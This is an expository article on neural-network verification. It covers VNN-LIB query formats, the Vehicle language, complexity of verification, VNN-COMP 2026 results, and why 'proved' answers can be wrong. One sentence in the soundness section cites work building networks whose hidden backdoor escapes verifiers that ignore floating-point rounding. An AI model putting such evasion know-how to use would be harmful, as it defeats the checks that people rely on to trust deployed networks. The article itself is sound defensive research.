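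Their proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. With smooth components, this function is real-analytic (a power series describes it near every point), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two states differ. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of producing a collision, where both prompts give the same hidden state. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same holds for all pairs at once. They also show that gradient descent with step sizes below 1 can't map a set of weights with positive volume to one with zero volume, so training doesn't create collisions.

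The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. Nikolaou and colleagues also say that quantization, which rounds weights or activations to a few possible values, can create collisions. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also recovered exact prompts from the hidden states at every position by trying each token in the vocabulary until the state matched.

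*Injective* here refers only to real prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are built from parts that can map different inputs to the same output, so a transformer isn't guaranteed to be invertible for arbitrary inputs. The two positions are compatible, because prompts are a finite set of isolated points, while arbitrary input vectors fill a continuous space. A verifier usually works with the continuous space. For example, the boxes around sentence embeddings in the chatbot filter consist almost entirely of points that match no sentence, and the theorem doesn't apply to those points.

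The result also doesn't establish anything about labels. A filter that sorts prompts into "harmful" and "harmless" has only two labels, so a huge number of prompts must share each label or at least one of them, however distinct their hidden states are. Distinct states preserve the information needed to tell two prompts apart, but the theorem gives no minimum distance between those states, and a filter trained on them can still label a harmful prompt "harmless".

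## What specification languages can and cannot state

Most of the properties described so far involve hidden neurons or two copies of a network. VNN-LIB, the common format for verification queries, could not refer to either until December 2025.

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes version 1.0 of VNN-LIB. A verification task consists of two files. One holds the network in ONNX, a format for moving trained models between machine-learning programs. The other lists conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, in a notation borrowed from logic solvers.

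Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a cruise control network that takes a car's speed, its speed relative to another car and the distance between them, and outputs an acceleration. The requirement is that the acceleration stays between −3 and 1. A competition file, written in VNN-LIB, must describe violations of the requirement, so its writer has to specify an acceleration "below −3 or above 1". If the writer forgets to negate the requirement, the solver returns an input with an acceptable acceleration as a counterexample. Cordeiro and colleagues list this manual negation among the format's faults. They also note that a robustness requirement that fits on one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, because every pixel needs its own bounds.

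### Changing the network to fit the format

Demarchi and colleagues give a general definition in which a property may involve the output of any layer, but the standard covers only the network's input and final output. People who wanted to express anything else changed the network.

For non-ambiguity on the small network, one would add the totals of h1, h2 and h3 to the outputs. In a deeper network, a total t can pass through later ReLU layers unchanged as ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). For score separation, one would put two copies of the network in one file, much as Boetius and Leue do for global robustness. Together they form a single network whose twelve outputs are the scores and totals of both copies, so the whole property becomes a condition on its outputs.

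Benchmark designers routinely add to the network what the specification language cannot state, as the descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues show. One benchmark requires the output of an aircraft taxiing controller to stay close to a linear function of its inputs. Its designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output layer, because they could not otherwise compare inputs with outputs. Another benchmark tests a network that predicts power flows in an electricity grid. Its designers built the physical equations into the network because VNN-LIB has no sines or cosines.

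Roy and colleagues object that the solver then checks a different file from the one that runs in the product. A mistake in the added layers could invalidate a proof without anyone noticing. The risk is small when those layers only copy a few numbers, but greater in some benchmarks that combine a model of a physical system, its constraints and its control policy in one network.

Roy and colleagues also object that the solver can't share bounds between the two copies of the network. It treats them as separate networks, so it computes everything twice. They expect sharing to improve efficiency "drastically", but they give no measurements. The gain also depends on the property. In score separation, each copy must follow a different pattern, so a bound that relies on one copy's pattern doesn't hold for the other. Only bounds that follow from the shared input range apply to both.

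### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* on 14 December 2025. Roy and colleagues published the formal account in May 2026.

A query now declares one or more networks and then lists assertions, all of which must hold. Each declaration names the network's inputs and outputs and gives their shapes and number types. A "declare-hidden" line does the same for a value inside the network. A second declaration can be marked "equal-to" if it refers to the same file as the first, or "isomorphic-to" if its network has the same structure but different weights, for example after retraining. The number type can be one the network uses, such as 32-bit floating point, or "real", which lets the solver ignore rounding errors.

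VNN-LIB 1.0 had no official grammar, and solvers accepted slightly different variants of it. Version 2.0 has a grammar, typing rules and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues also wrote these definitions in Agda, a language that lets a computer check that they fit together. The meaning of a query about a real network is still only as precise as the documentation of ONNX, the network's file format. Cordeiro and colleagues quote the documentation of the convolution operator, whose only explanation is that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Roy and colleagues therefore list what a precise definition of ONNX would have to supply and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list, but nobody has yet written that definition.

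### Queries for the small network

In the queries below, numbering starts at zero, so S[0], S[1] and S[2] are the scores for A, B and C. Operators come before their operands. Each file starts with a line giving the version number, which is omitted here.

The first query looks for an input that gets the forbidden label B in a box from an earlier example:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
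  (declare-output S real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.90) (<= X[0] 0.95)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.96) (<= X[1] 1.00)))
(assert (> S[1] S[0]))
(assert (> S[1] S[2]))
```

The query is unsatisfiable because the label on this box is always C. It would work in version 1.0 with different variable names.

Non-ambiguity needs the hidden neurons. Suppose the pattern for A is "h1 on" and the pattern for B is "h2 on", and the network file stores the three totals under the name "totals":

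```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-hidden T real [3] "totals")
  (declare-output S real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> T[0] 0.0))
(assert (> T[1] 0.0))
```

This query is also unsatisfiable. No assertion mentions the scores, but the grammar requires every network to declare an output.

The variable T should hold the neurons' totals before ReLU. If it held their outputs after ReLU, which are never negative, a condition such as "at least 0" would be true of every input.

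For score separation, take "h1 on, h2 off, h3 off" for A and "h1 on, h2 off, h3 on" for C:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-hidden T real [3] "totals")
  (declare-output S real [3]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input Y real [2])
  (declare-hidden U real [3] "totals")
  (declare-output R real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0) (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
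(assert (and (>= Y[0] 0.0) (<= Y[0] 1.0) (>= Y[1] 0.0) (<= Y[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (> T[0] 0.0) (<= T[1] 0.0) (<= T[2] 0.0)))
(assert (and (> U[0] 0.0) (<= U[1] 0.0) (> U[2] 0.0)))
(assert (and (== S[0] R[0]) (== S[1] R[1]) (== S[2] R[2])))
```

Again there is no solution.

The same format can express the more general claim that inputs with different states in any neuron never get the same scores. The two assertions about patterns give way to a single one:

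```
(assert (or (and (> T[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 0.0))
            (and (> T[1] 0.0) (<= U[1] 0.0))
            (and (> T[2] 0.0) (<= U[2] 0.0))))
```

One direction per neuron is enough because X and Y can swap places. The claim holds for the small network, where each score is positive exactly when its own neuron is on. The digit network of Geng and colleagues has 1,024 hidden neurons, so it would need 1,024 alternatives.

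Version 2.0 does little to shorten queries. Assertions still refer to single numbers, and the language has no loops or reusable definitions. The non-ambiguity query for the digits 0 and 1 at δ = 0.99 needs 1,568 bounds on pixels and 1,496 conditions on neurons, with one condition for each listed neuron in each pattern.

Hidden variables also weaken one of the standard's design principles. Roy and colleagues want a query to keep working after someone exports the model again, so the names of inputs and outputs needn't match those in the file. A hidden variable, however, must use the exact internal name, so the query stops working if an export tool renames that value or merges it into another step.

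### Where "on" and "off" meet

Version 2.0 can require a total above zero for "on" and a total of zero or less for "off", but a solver may treat ">" and ">=" as the same. Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, could not read strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

If a query encodes "on" as "at least 0" and "off" as "at most 0", it has solutions even for two patterns that conflict, such as "h1 on, h2 off" and "h1 off, h2 on". Both totals are zero at (0.3, 0.3) and at every other point on the diagonal, which satisfies all four conditions. Any two conflicting patterns can appear to overlap if some input brings the conflicting neurons to exactly zero and satisfies the remaining conditions.

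One remedy is to require a small margin, such as a total of at least 0.001 for "on". Every solution is then a real overlap, but an unsatisfiable result does not cover inputs with totals between 0 and 0.001. The looser query can give false solutions but no false proofs. For the two patterns here, the looser query is satisfiable and the query with the margin is not, so running both does not settle whether they overlap.

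A solver that can maximise would settle whether any input fits both patterns, "h1 on" and "h2 on". It would find the largest value that the smaller of the two totals can take. That value is zero, so no input switches both neurons on. VNN-LIB has no way to request a maximum, so a user would have to call an optimisation program such as Gurobi directly.

### Which solvers accept the new queries

Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with both a version 1.0 and a version 2.0 file, so tools could fall back on version 1.0 when they did not support something in version 2.0. The version 2.0 files therefore prove little about the new features.

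Four benchmarks in the smaller extended track existed only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of them, so the names are the only guide to what they test. "Monotonic" presumably means that raising an input must never lower an output, which takes two copies of one network. "Isomorphic" is the keyword for two networks with the same structure. Each benchmark had 50 problems, and the table gives the number of proofs and of counterexamples:

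| Tool | Cruise control, non-linear | ACAS Xu, isomorphic | ACAS Xu, monotonic | Smart turn, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 and 16 | 46 and 4 | 0 and 50 | 0 and 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 and 17 | 34 and 4 | 0 and 50 | 0 and 50 |
| PyRAT | 32 and 17 | 40 and 0 | 0 and 50 | – |
| CORA | – | 28 and 4 | 0 and 47 | – |
| NNV | 18 and 1 | – | 0 and 50 | – |
| n2v | 23 and 16 | – | – | – |

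The isomorphic benchmark is the best evidence that current tools can prove statements about two networks at once. PyRAT's developers credit their success to a method that tracks relations between inputs and between networks. The monotonic benchmark is much weaker evidence, because every problem had a counterexample, which a tool can find by searching even if it cannot prove the property.

The cruise control results contain a contradiction. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 problems and found 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each found 17. So on at least one problem, α,β-CROWN reported a proof and the other two reported a counterexample. No tool lost points, probably because the competition tolerates counterexamples that narrowly miss the required conditions.

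None of the four names suggests conditions on hidden neurons, and no tool description mentions support for them. Marabou, which Geng and colleagues used for their pattern proofs, did not take part. Version 2.0 can express the pattern properties, but the competition doesn't show that any solver accepts them in this format.

The standard allows for such gaps by defining subsets of the language, which Daggitt compares to the "logics" of older solver formats, and a command with which a solver reports what it supports. The VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these reports, so users can search for solvers that accept, for example, a certain kind of arithmetic together with convolutional layers.

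Products of variables show why this matters. The grammar allows them, so a limit on the Euclidean distance between two inputs is a legal condition:

(x1 − y1)² + (x2 − y2)² ≤ ε²

But a verifier built on linear programming can't handle that condition directly. A user who wants to use many tools can instead limit the largest change in any coordinate, which takes only linear inequalities.

### What no query can express

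A query can only be used to check whether some input, or list of inputs, makes every assertion true, so an unsatisfiable result proves a statement that begins "for every x and every y". Because the assertions can't contain "for every" or "there is", a query can't express a statement that begins "for every x there is a y".

An example for the small network is the claim that every input with the pattern "h1 on, h2 off, h3 off" has the same A score as some input with the pattern "h1 on, h2 off, h3 on". The claim holds when x1 − x2 = d is less than 1, because the input (1, 1 − d) has the second pattern and the same score. It fails only at (1, 0), where A = 2, because A stays below 2 wherever h1 and h3 are both on. Running the network on (1, 0) is not enough to show this failure. That takes a proof about every input with the second pattern, so a solver could not support its answer with a counterexample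 that anyone can check.

The difficulty disappears if the second choice comes from a finite list. For example, one might claim that every image that follows the pattern for 1 lies within 0.3 of some training image of a 1. A counterexample would have to differ from each of about 6,000 training images by more than 0.3 in at least one pixel. A query can state this by joining the pixel comparisons for each training image with "or", though it needs more than nine million comparisons.

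Some claims need several queries with different results. To show that Coarsen's 491-neuron pattern for the digit 1 is minimal, the query with the full pattern must be unsatisfiable, and the 491 queries that each leave out a different neuron must be satisfiable. No single VNN-LIB file can combine these results.

Specification languages cannot state the problem of finding the smallest safe lead, which VHAGaR computes. As with the maximum above, a query can only test one proposed value at a time.

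A VNN-LIB query cannot count or average. It cannot state that a network mislabels at most one in a thousand images from a particular camera, because VNN-LIB has no way to express how often inputs occur. It also cannot express the probabilities used in randomized smoothing. For a query about stop signs, someone must still define the set of stop signs.

Other apparent limits can be worked around. VNN-LIB has no exponential function, but a query can still express softmax confidence by declaring a second network that only computes softmax and requiring its inputs to equal the classifier's scores. The format can then express the confidence versions of global robustness without any change to the deployed file, though a given solver may not be able to handle the extra network.

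### Vehicle and the case for better languages

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that these difficulties make verification a programming-language problem. A team may write the same requirement as a training objective, as a query for a verifier and as an assumption in the proof of a larger system. Nothing ensures that the versions agree, and earlier work found mismatches between training and verification even for simple robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues would prefer one language that a compiler translates for each purpose.

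Vehicle is one attempt at this. It is a functional language with quantifiers, reusable definitions and direct access to datasets. The requirement from the first section, that the label is A whenever x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.4, could look like this:

```
@network
f : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [3]

inSquare : Tensor Rat [2] -> Bool
inSquare x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

labelA : Tensor Rat [2] -> Bool
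labelA x = f x ! 0 > f x ! 1 and f x ! 0 > f x ! 2

@property
alwaysA : Bool
alwaysA = forall x . inSquare x and x ! 0 >= x ! 1 + 0.4 => labelA x
```

The writer states what should hold, and the compiler works out the cases that would violate it, here with one query for B and one for C. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, the compiler saves the queries with a plan that records how they relate to the original property. The specification is also shorter, since "forall i" replaces a separate line for each pixel.

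Vehicle's type system catches some errors before any solver runs, such as a mismatch between a specification for 28 × 28 images and a network that expects another size. Cordeiro and colleagues compare Vehicle with CAISAR, which connects to more verifiers and accepts several networks but can't check sizes this way.

For activation patterns, though, Vehicle is no improvement on version 1.0. It treats a network as a function from inputs to outputs, so a specification cannot refer to hidden neurons directly. A user still has to add a neuron's total to the output to mention it, and Vehicle's documentation lists support only for networks with a single input node and a single output node. The page on verification lists only Marabou's own query format as a target, not VNN-LIB. Vehicle has both universal and existential quantifiers, but no satisfiability query corresponds directly to "for every x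 there is a y".

Several of the people who make this argument also develop Vehicle, CAISAR or VNN-LIB, so it is unsurprising that they favor better languages. The mismatches they cite are still a good reason to want a better language. For the pattern properties, however, missing syntax was never the main obstacle. Geng and colleagues proved non-ambiguity in 2023 by setting up the conditions in Marabou. A shared format lets other teams run the same query on other solvers, but it doesn't reduce the number of on/off combinations that a solver has to rule out.

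### The properties compared

Cordeiro and colleagues use "hyperproperty" for any guarantee that covers all inputs, not just those near the data. Pattern robustness is a hyperproperty by that definition, even though checking it requires only one copy of the network. The table instead lists how many copies of the network each property requires. "Modified network" means that version 1.0 can express the property only after someone changes the network file.

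| Property | Copies | Hidden neurons | Quantifiers | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 1 | No | Every x | Yes | Yes |
| Forbidden misclassification, margin property | 1 | No | Every x | Yes | Yes |
| Pattern robustness | 1 | Yes | Every x | Modified network | Yes |
| Non-ambiguity | 1 | Yes | Every x | Modified network | Yes |
| Label separation | 2, or 1 with several queries | Yes | Every x and y | Modified network | Yes |
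| Score separation | 2 | Yes | Every x and y | Modified network | Yes |
| Global robustness with a required lead | 2 | No | Every x and y | Modified network | Yes |
| Global robustness with softmax confidence | 2 | No | Every x and y | Modified network | With a helper network |
| Minimal pattern | 1 | Yes | Every x, then some x for each neuron | Modified network, several queries | Several queries |
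| Smallest safe lead | 2 | No | Smallest value that works for every x and y | Modified network, one value at a time | One value at a time |
| Every score in one region also occurs in another | 2 | Yes | For every x, some y | No | No |
| Share of real images that get a wrong label | 1 | No | Average over a distribution | No | No |
| No stop sign gets the label "speed limit" | 1 | No | Every x in an undefined set | No | No |

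## How hard the proofs are and how far they can be trusted

A property that fits into a query file may still be too hard for any solver. In their 2023 paper, Geng and colleagues misapply Rice's theorem when they write that verifying any non-trivial property of a neural network is undecidable, meaning that no program could settle every case even with unlimited time. The theorem concerns general programs, which may run forever, but a feed-forward network always stops after a fixed number of steps.

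The problem is decidable for ReLU networks and linear conditions because there are finitely many full activation patterns and a linear program settles each one. The same passage of the paper describes Marabou as a complete method, which it couldn't be if the problem were undecidable.

This procedure doesn't cover smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which stay nonlinear whatever state a neuron is in. But on a real computer, even networks that use these functions have finitely many possible inputs, and running the network on all of them would settle any property. That would take too long in practice, because there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel.

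### Why the problem is NP-hard

Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the *Reluplex* paper with showing that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r".

One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of such translations. Each network has one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. A network of that size can work as follows. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the clause "p or q or not r" becomes the neuron

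ReLU(r − p − q)

If all inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output of the network, y1, is 1 minus the sum of all clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the second output, y2, adds up the following expression for every variable:

ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − 0.5)

This is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. So an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that answered all such queries quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

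A two-copy query is an ordinary query about a network twice as large, so it is in the same complexity class, though it squares the number of combinations. A linear program can settle non-ambiguity for a single hidden layer, but this is a special case, because conditions on the outputs of such a network can already encode 3-SAT.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Four tools solved all 100 formulas in the benchmark, which have up to 100 variables, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

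### What verifiers can settle today

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven tools and 25 benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems in the main track. These are some of its results, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

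| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filters for chatbot and medical questions | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
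| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny but contain several kinds of nonlinear function that are harder to bound than ReLU.

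These figures also don't show how often a proof succeeds on ordinary images, because the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed the images that a simple verifier could already handle. For the transformers, they also removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92% of the main track's problems and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

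Local robustness is still the most commonly tested property. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. Eleven test whether a network's answer stays correct around a given example, including examples changed by a generator or by rewording. Two combine such tests with others, and three use artificial networks or randomly chosen conditions. The remaining seven check other properties, such as the collision-avoidance rules, the stability of a controller or the physical limits of an electricity grid. Class patterns do not appear in any of the descriptions.

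The networks in the pattern proofs are small by comparison. Geng and colleagues' digit network has 1,024 hidden neurons and about 400,000 parameters, and their largest network has 2,568 ReLUs. Tools for global robustness have handled networks of similar size, about 2,000 neurons.

But comparing size alone exaggerates the gap. Many of the competition's image problems allow changes of only a few brightness steps, so many neurons keep the same state throughout the box and the verifier doesn't have to split on them. The proof for the digit 1 covers all possible images and leaves about 279 neurons free, yet Marabou completed it on an ordinary processor. Newer tools that run on graphics processors might handle larger patterns, but the competition hasn't tested this.

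### More processors and more kinds of network

Large networks also run into memory limits, because a graphics processor has to hold both the weights and the matrices that describe the linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing this load between two processors.

The first splits the weights and the matrices. On a network with 262,144 hidden neurons, this cut peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. However, it can loosen the bounds in deeper networks, because the method falls back on interval bounds for some hidden neurons. On digit networks with 256 neurons per layer, the final bounds were unchanged for the shallowest network, up to 5.6 looser for the middle one and up to 792 looser for the deepest, which is still sound but useless for most proofs.

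The second method stores the weights in pieces and assembles one layer at a time. It gives the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. With branch and bound, it did not reduce memory on the deepest digit network, whose weights take up only 1.5 megabytes. The verifier also stores the adjustable slopes of the linear bounds for every neuron in every open case, and these take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Neither method reduces the number of cases, so neither would shorten the search through 279 free neurons.

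*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing verifier to graph networks, video classifiers and fairness properties. For networks too large for exact analysis, the tool also has a mode that runs the network on sampled inputs and gives a statistical guarantee. This guarantee can be useful, but it isn't a proof in the sense used so far, because it doesn't rule out a rare counterexample.

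### What "unknown" and timeouts mean

Interval bounds can be too loose to prove a true property, as the first section showed, and so can the tighter linear bounds that most tools use. In the small network, the three hidden outputs h1, h2 and h3 never add up to more than 1, but interval bounds give a total of 3. For linear bounds, each neuron's total t lies between −1 and 1, and on that range ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2. Adding the three bounds gives

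h1 + h2 + h3 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2 ≤ 2

This bound is still above the limit of 1, so the verifier returns "unknown". Splitting on h1 lowers the bound to 1.5, and also splitting on h3 lowers it to 1, which completes the proof.

A complete verifier would keep splitting until it reached an answer, but it may run out of time first. Whether it does depends on the tool, the computer and the time limit as well as the property. *Reluplex* failed to decide property 7 of ACAS Xu in 2017, but three tools each did so in less than two minutes in 2026. The competition's rewritten networks are harder for verifiers than the originals, although the same properties hold for both.

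A timeout is an unreliable sign that the property holds, even though tools usually find counterexamples quickly. The benchmark SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where gradient searches tend to miss them. SuperSimple, which relies on such a search, found none in 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The benchmark's networks are artificial, so these results don't show how common hidden counterexamples are in practice.

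Timeouts can also make it impossible to compare networks. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark of robustly trained classifiers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For a change of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it proved that the standard network classifies 66.04% of images correctly and robustly, and it timed out on 6.58%. For a wider network, the figures were 60.28% and 14.33%. The true share therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the second. Because these ranges overlap, either network could be the more robust one.

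### When a "proved" answer is wrong

Most verifiers model networks using exact real-number arithmetic, but most networks run in floating point, which rounds the result of every operation. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, then an input p between 0 and 1, then −16,777,216. The exact total is p, so a verifier can prove that the neuron is on at p = 0.5. But 32-bit floating point rounds 16,777,216.5 to 16,777,216, so the total becomes zero and the neuron is off. Adding the two large numbers first would give the right answer, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

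Cordeiro and colleagues cite two studies of such errors. Jia and Rinard developed a method to search for inputs that violate a supposedly proved property when the network runs in floating point. Zombori and others built networks with a hidden backdoor that verifiers can't detect if they ignore rounding.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. The organisers of VNN-COMP announced that some inputs in the 2025 competition violated the property on one machine but not on another. They published one ranking with a small tolerance and one without, and only the fifth and sixth places changed. Differences between machines are hard to avoid because a graphics processor adds numbers in parallel, software may choose between several algorithms for the same layer while the network is running, and the ONNX format doesn't fix the order of operations.

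Rounding errors cannot invalidate the non-ambiguity proofs that rest on an open conflict between two patterns, because the conflict remains however the computer rounds.

Solvers also have bugs. Agate gave 955 wrong answers in the main track in 2026, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Established tools also made mistakes, with 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. A false counterexample is easy to catch by running the network on the input, but a false proof is harder to catch because someone has to find the counterexample that the tool missed. Ladner and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of error in their totals.

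A result labelled "proved" may not be a proof, as SobolBox shows. It estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and an optimisation search, and answers "unsat" if that range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs, because no other tool produced a counterexample to them. On a benchmark of image generators it got two problems wrong, almost certainly by reporting proofs where other tools found counterexamples.

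The results for vision transformers raise a similar doubt. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample, so a program that always printed "unsat", meaning the property holds, would also have received a full score. On another benchmark, where eight properties were false, ACT gave wrong answers on seven.

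### Certificates and other safeguards

A verifier can back up a proof with a certificate that a much simpler program checks. For a linear program without a solution, the certificate is a list of multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. Take the first specification for the small network, that the label is A whenever x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.4. If h3 is on, an exception in which C scores at least as high as A would have to satisfy

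3·x2 − x1 ≥ 1,  x1 − x2 ≥ 0.4,  −x1 ≥ −1

Multiplying these by 1, 3 and 2 and adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.2, which is impossible. The checker only has to multiply and add, and it doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers. A full certificate also lists the splits and gives multipliers for every case, so it can become very long.

Marabou can produce such certificates. Its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating point, so rounding could affect the check too. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a second checker written in Imandra, a language that lets users formally prove the checker correct. This second checker is slower because it uses exact arithmetic. Geng and colleagues report no certificates for their pattern proofs. The competition doesn't require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

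Even a perfect certificate covers only the network it describes. If that network uses real numbers, the certificate doesn't cover rounding in the deployed version. Partly for this reason, Roy and colleagues introduced number types in VNN-LIB 2.0, which let a user state which version the proof should cover. To cover the deployed version, a solver must account for the rounding, which can take a lot of computation. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only on CPUs, but they entered the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU.

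Networks that use only integers avoid some of these problems because the order of additions doesn't affect the result, as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. But they need different solvers. Programs that verify ordinary software could in principle check the deployed code itself, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these programs have difficulty handling the size and complexity of neural network code.

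Another option is to prove a property for a range of weights, so that rounding the weights within that range can't invalidate it. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST images and a network with five hidden layers. When the weights of one layer could vary by 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, their method proved that 69 images keep the right label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The new method's bounds were too loose to decide the other 31. The method covers rounding in the stored weights, but not yet the rounding that happens when a network calculates with integers.
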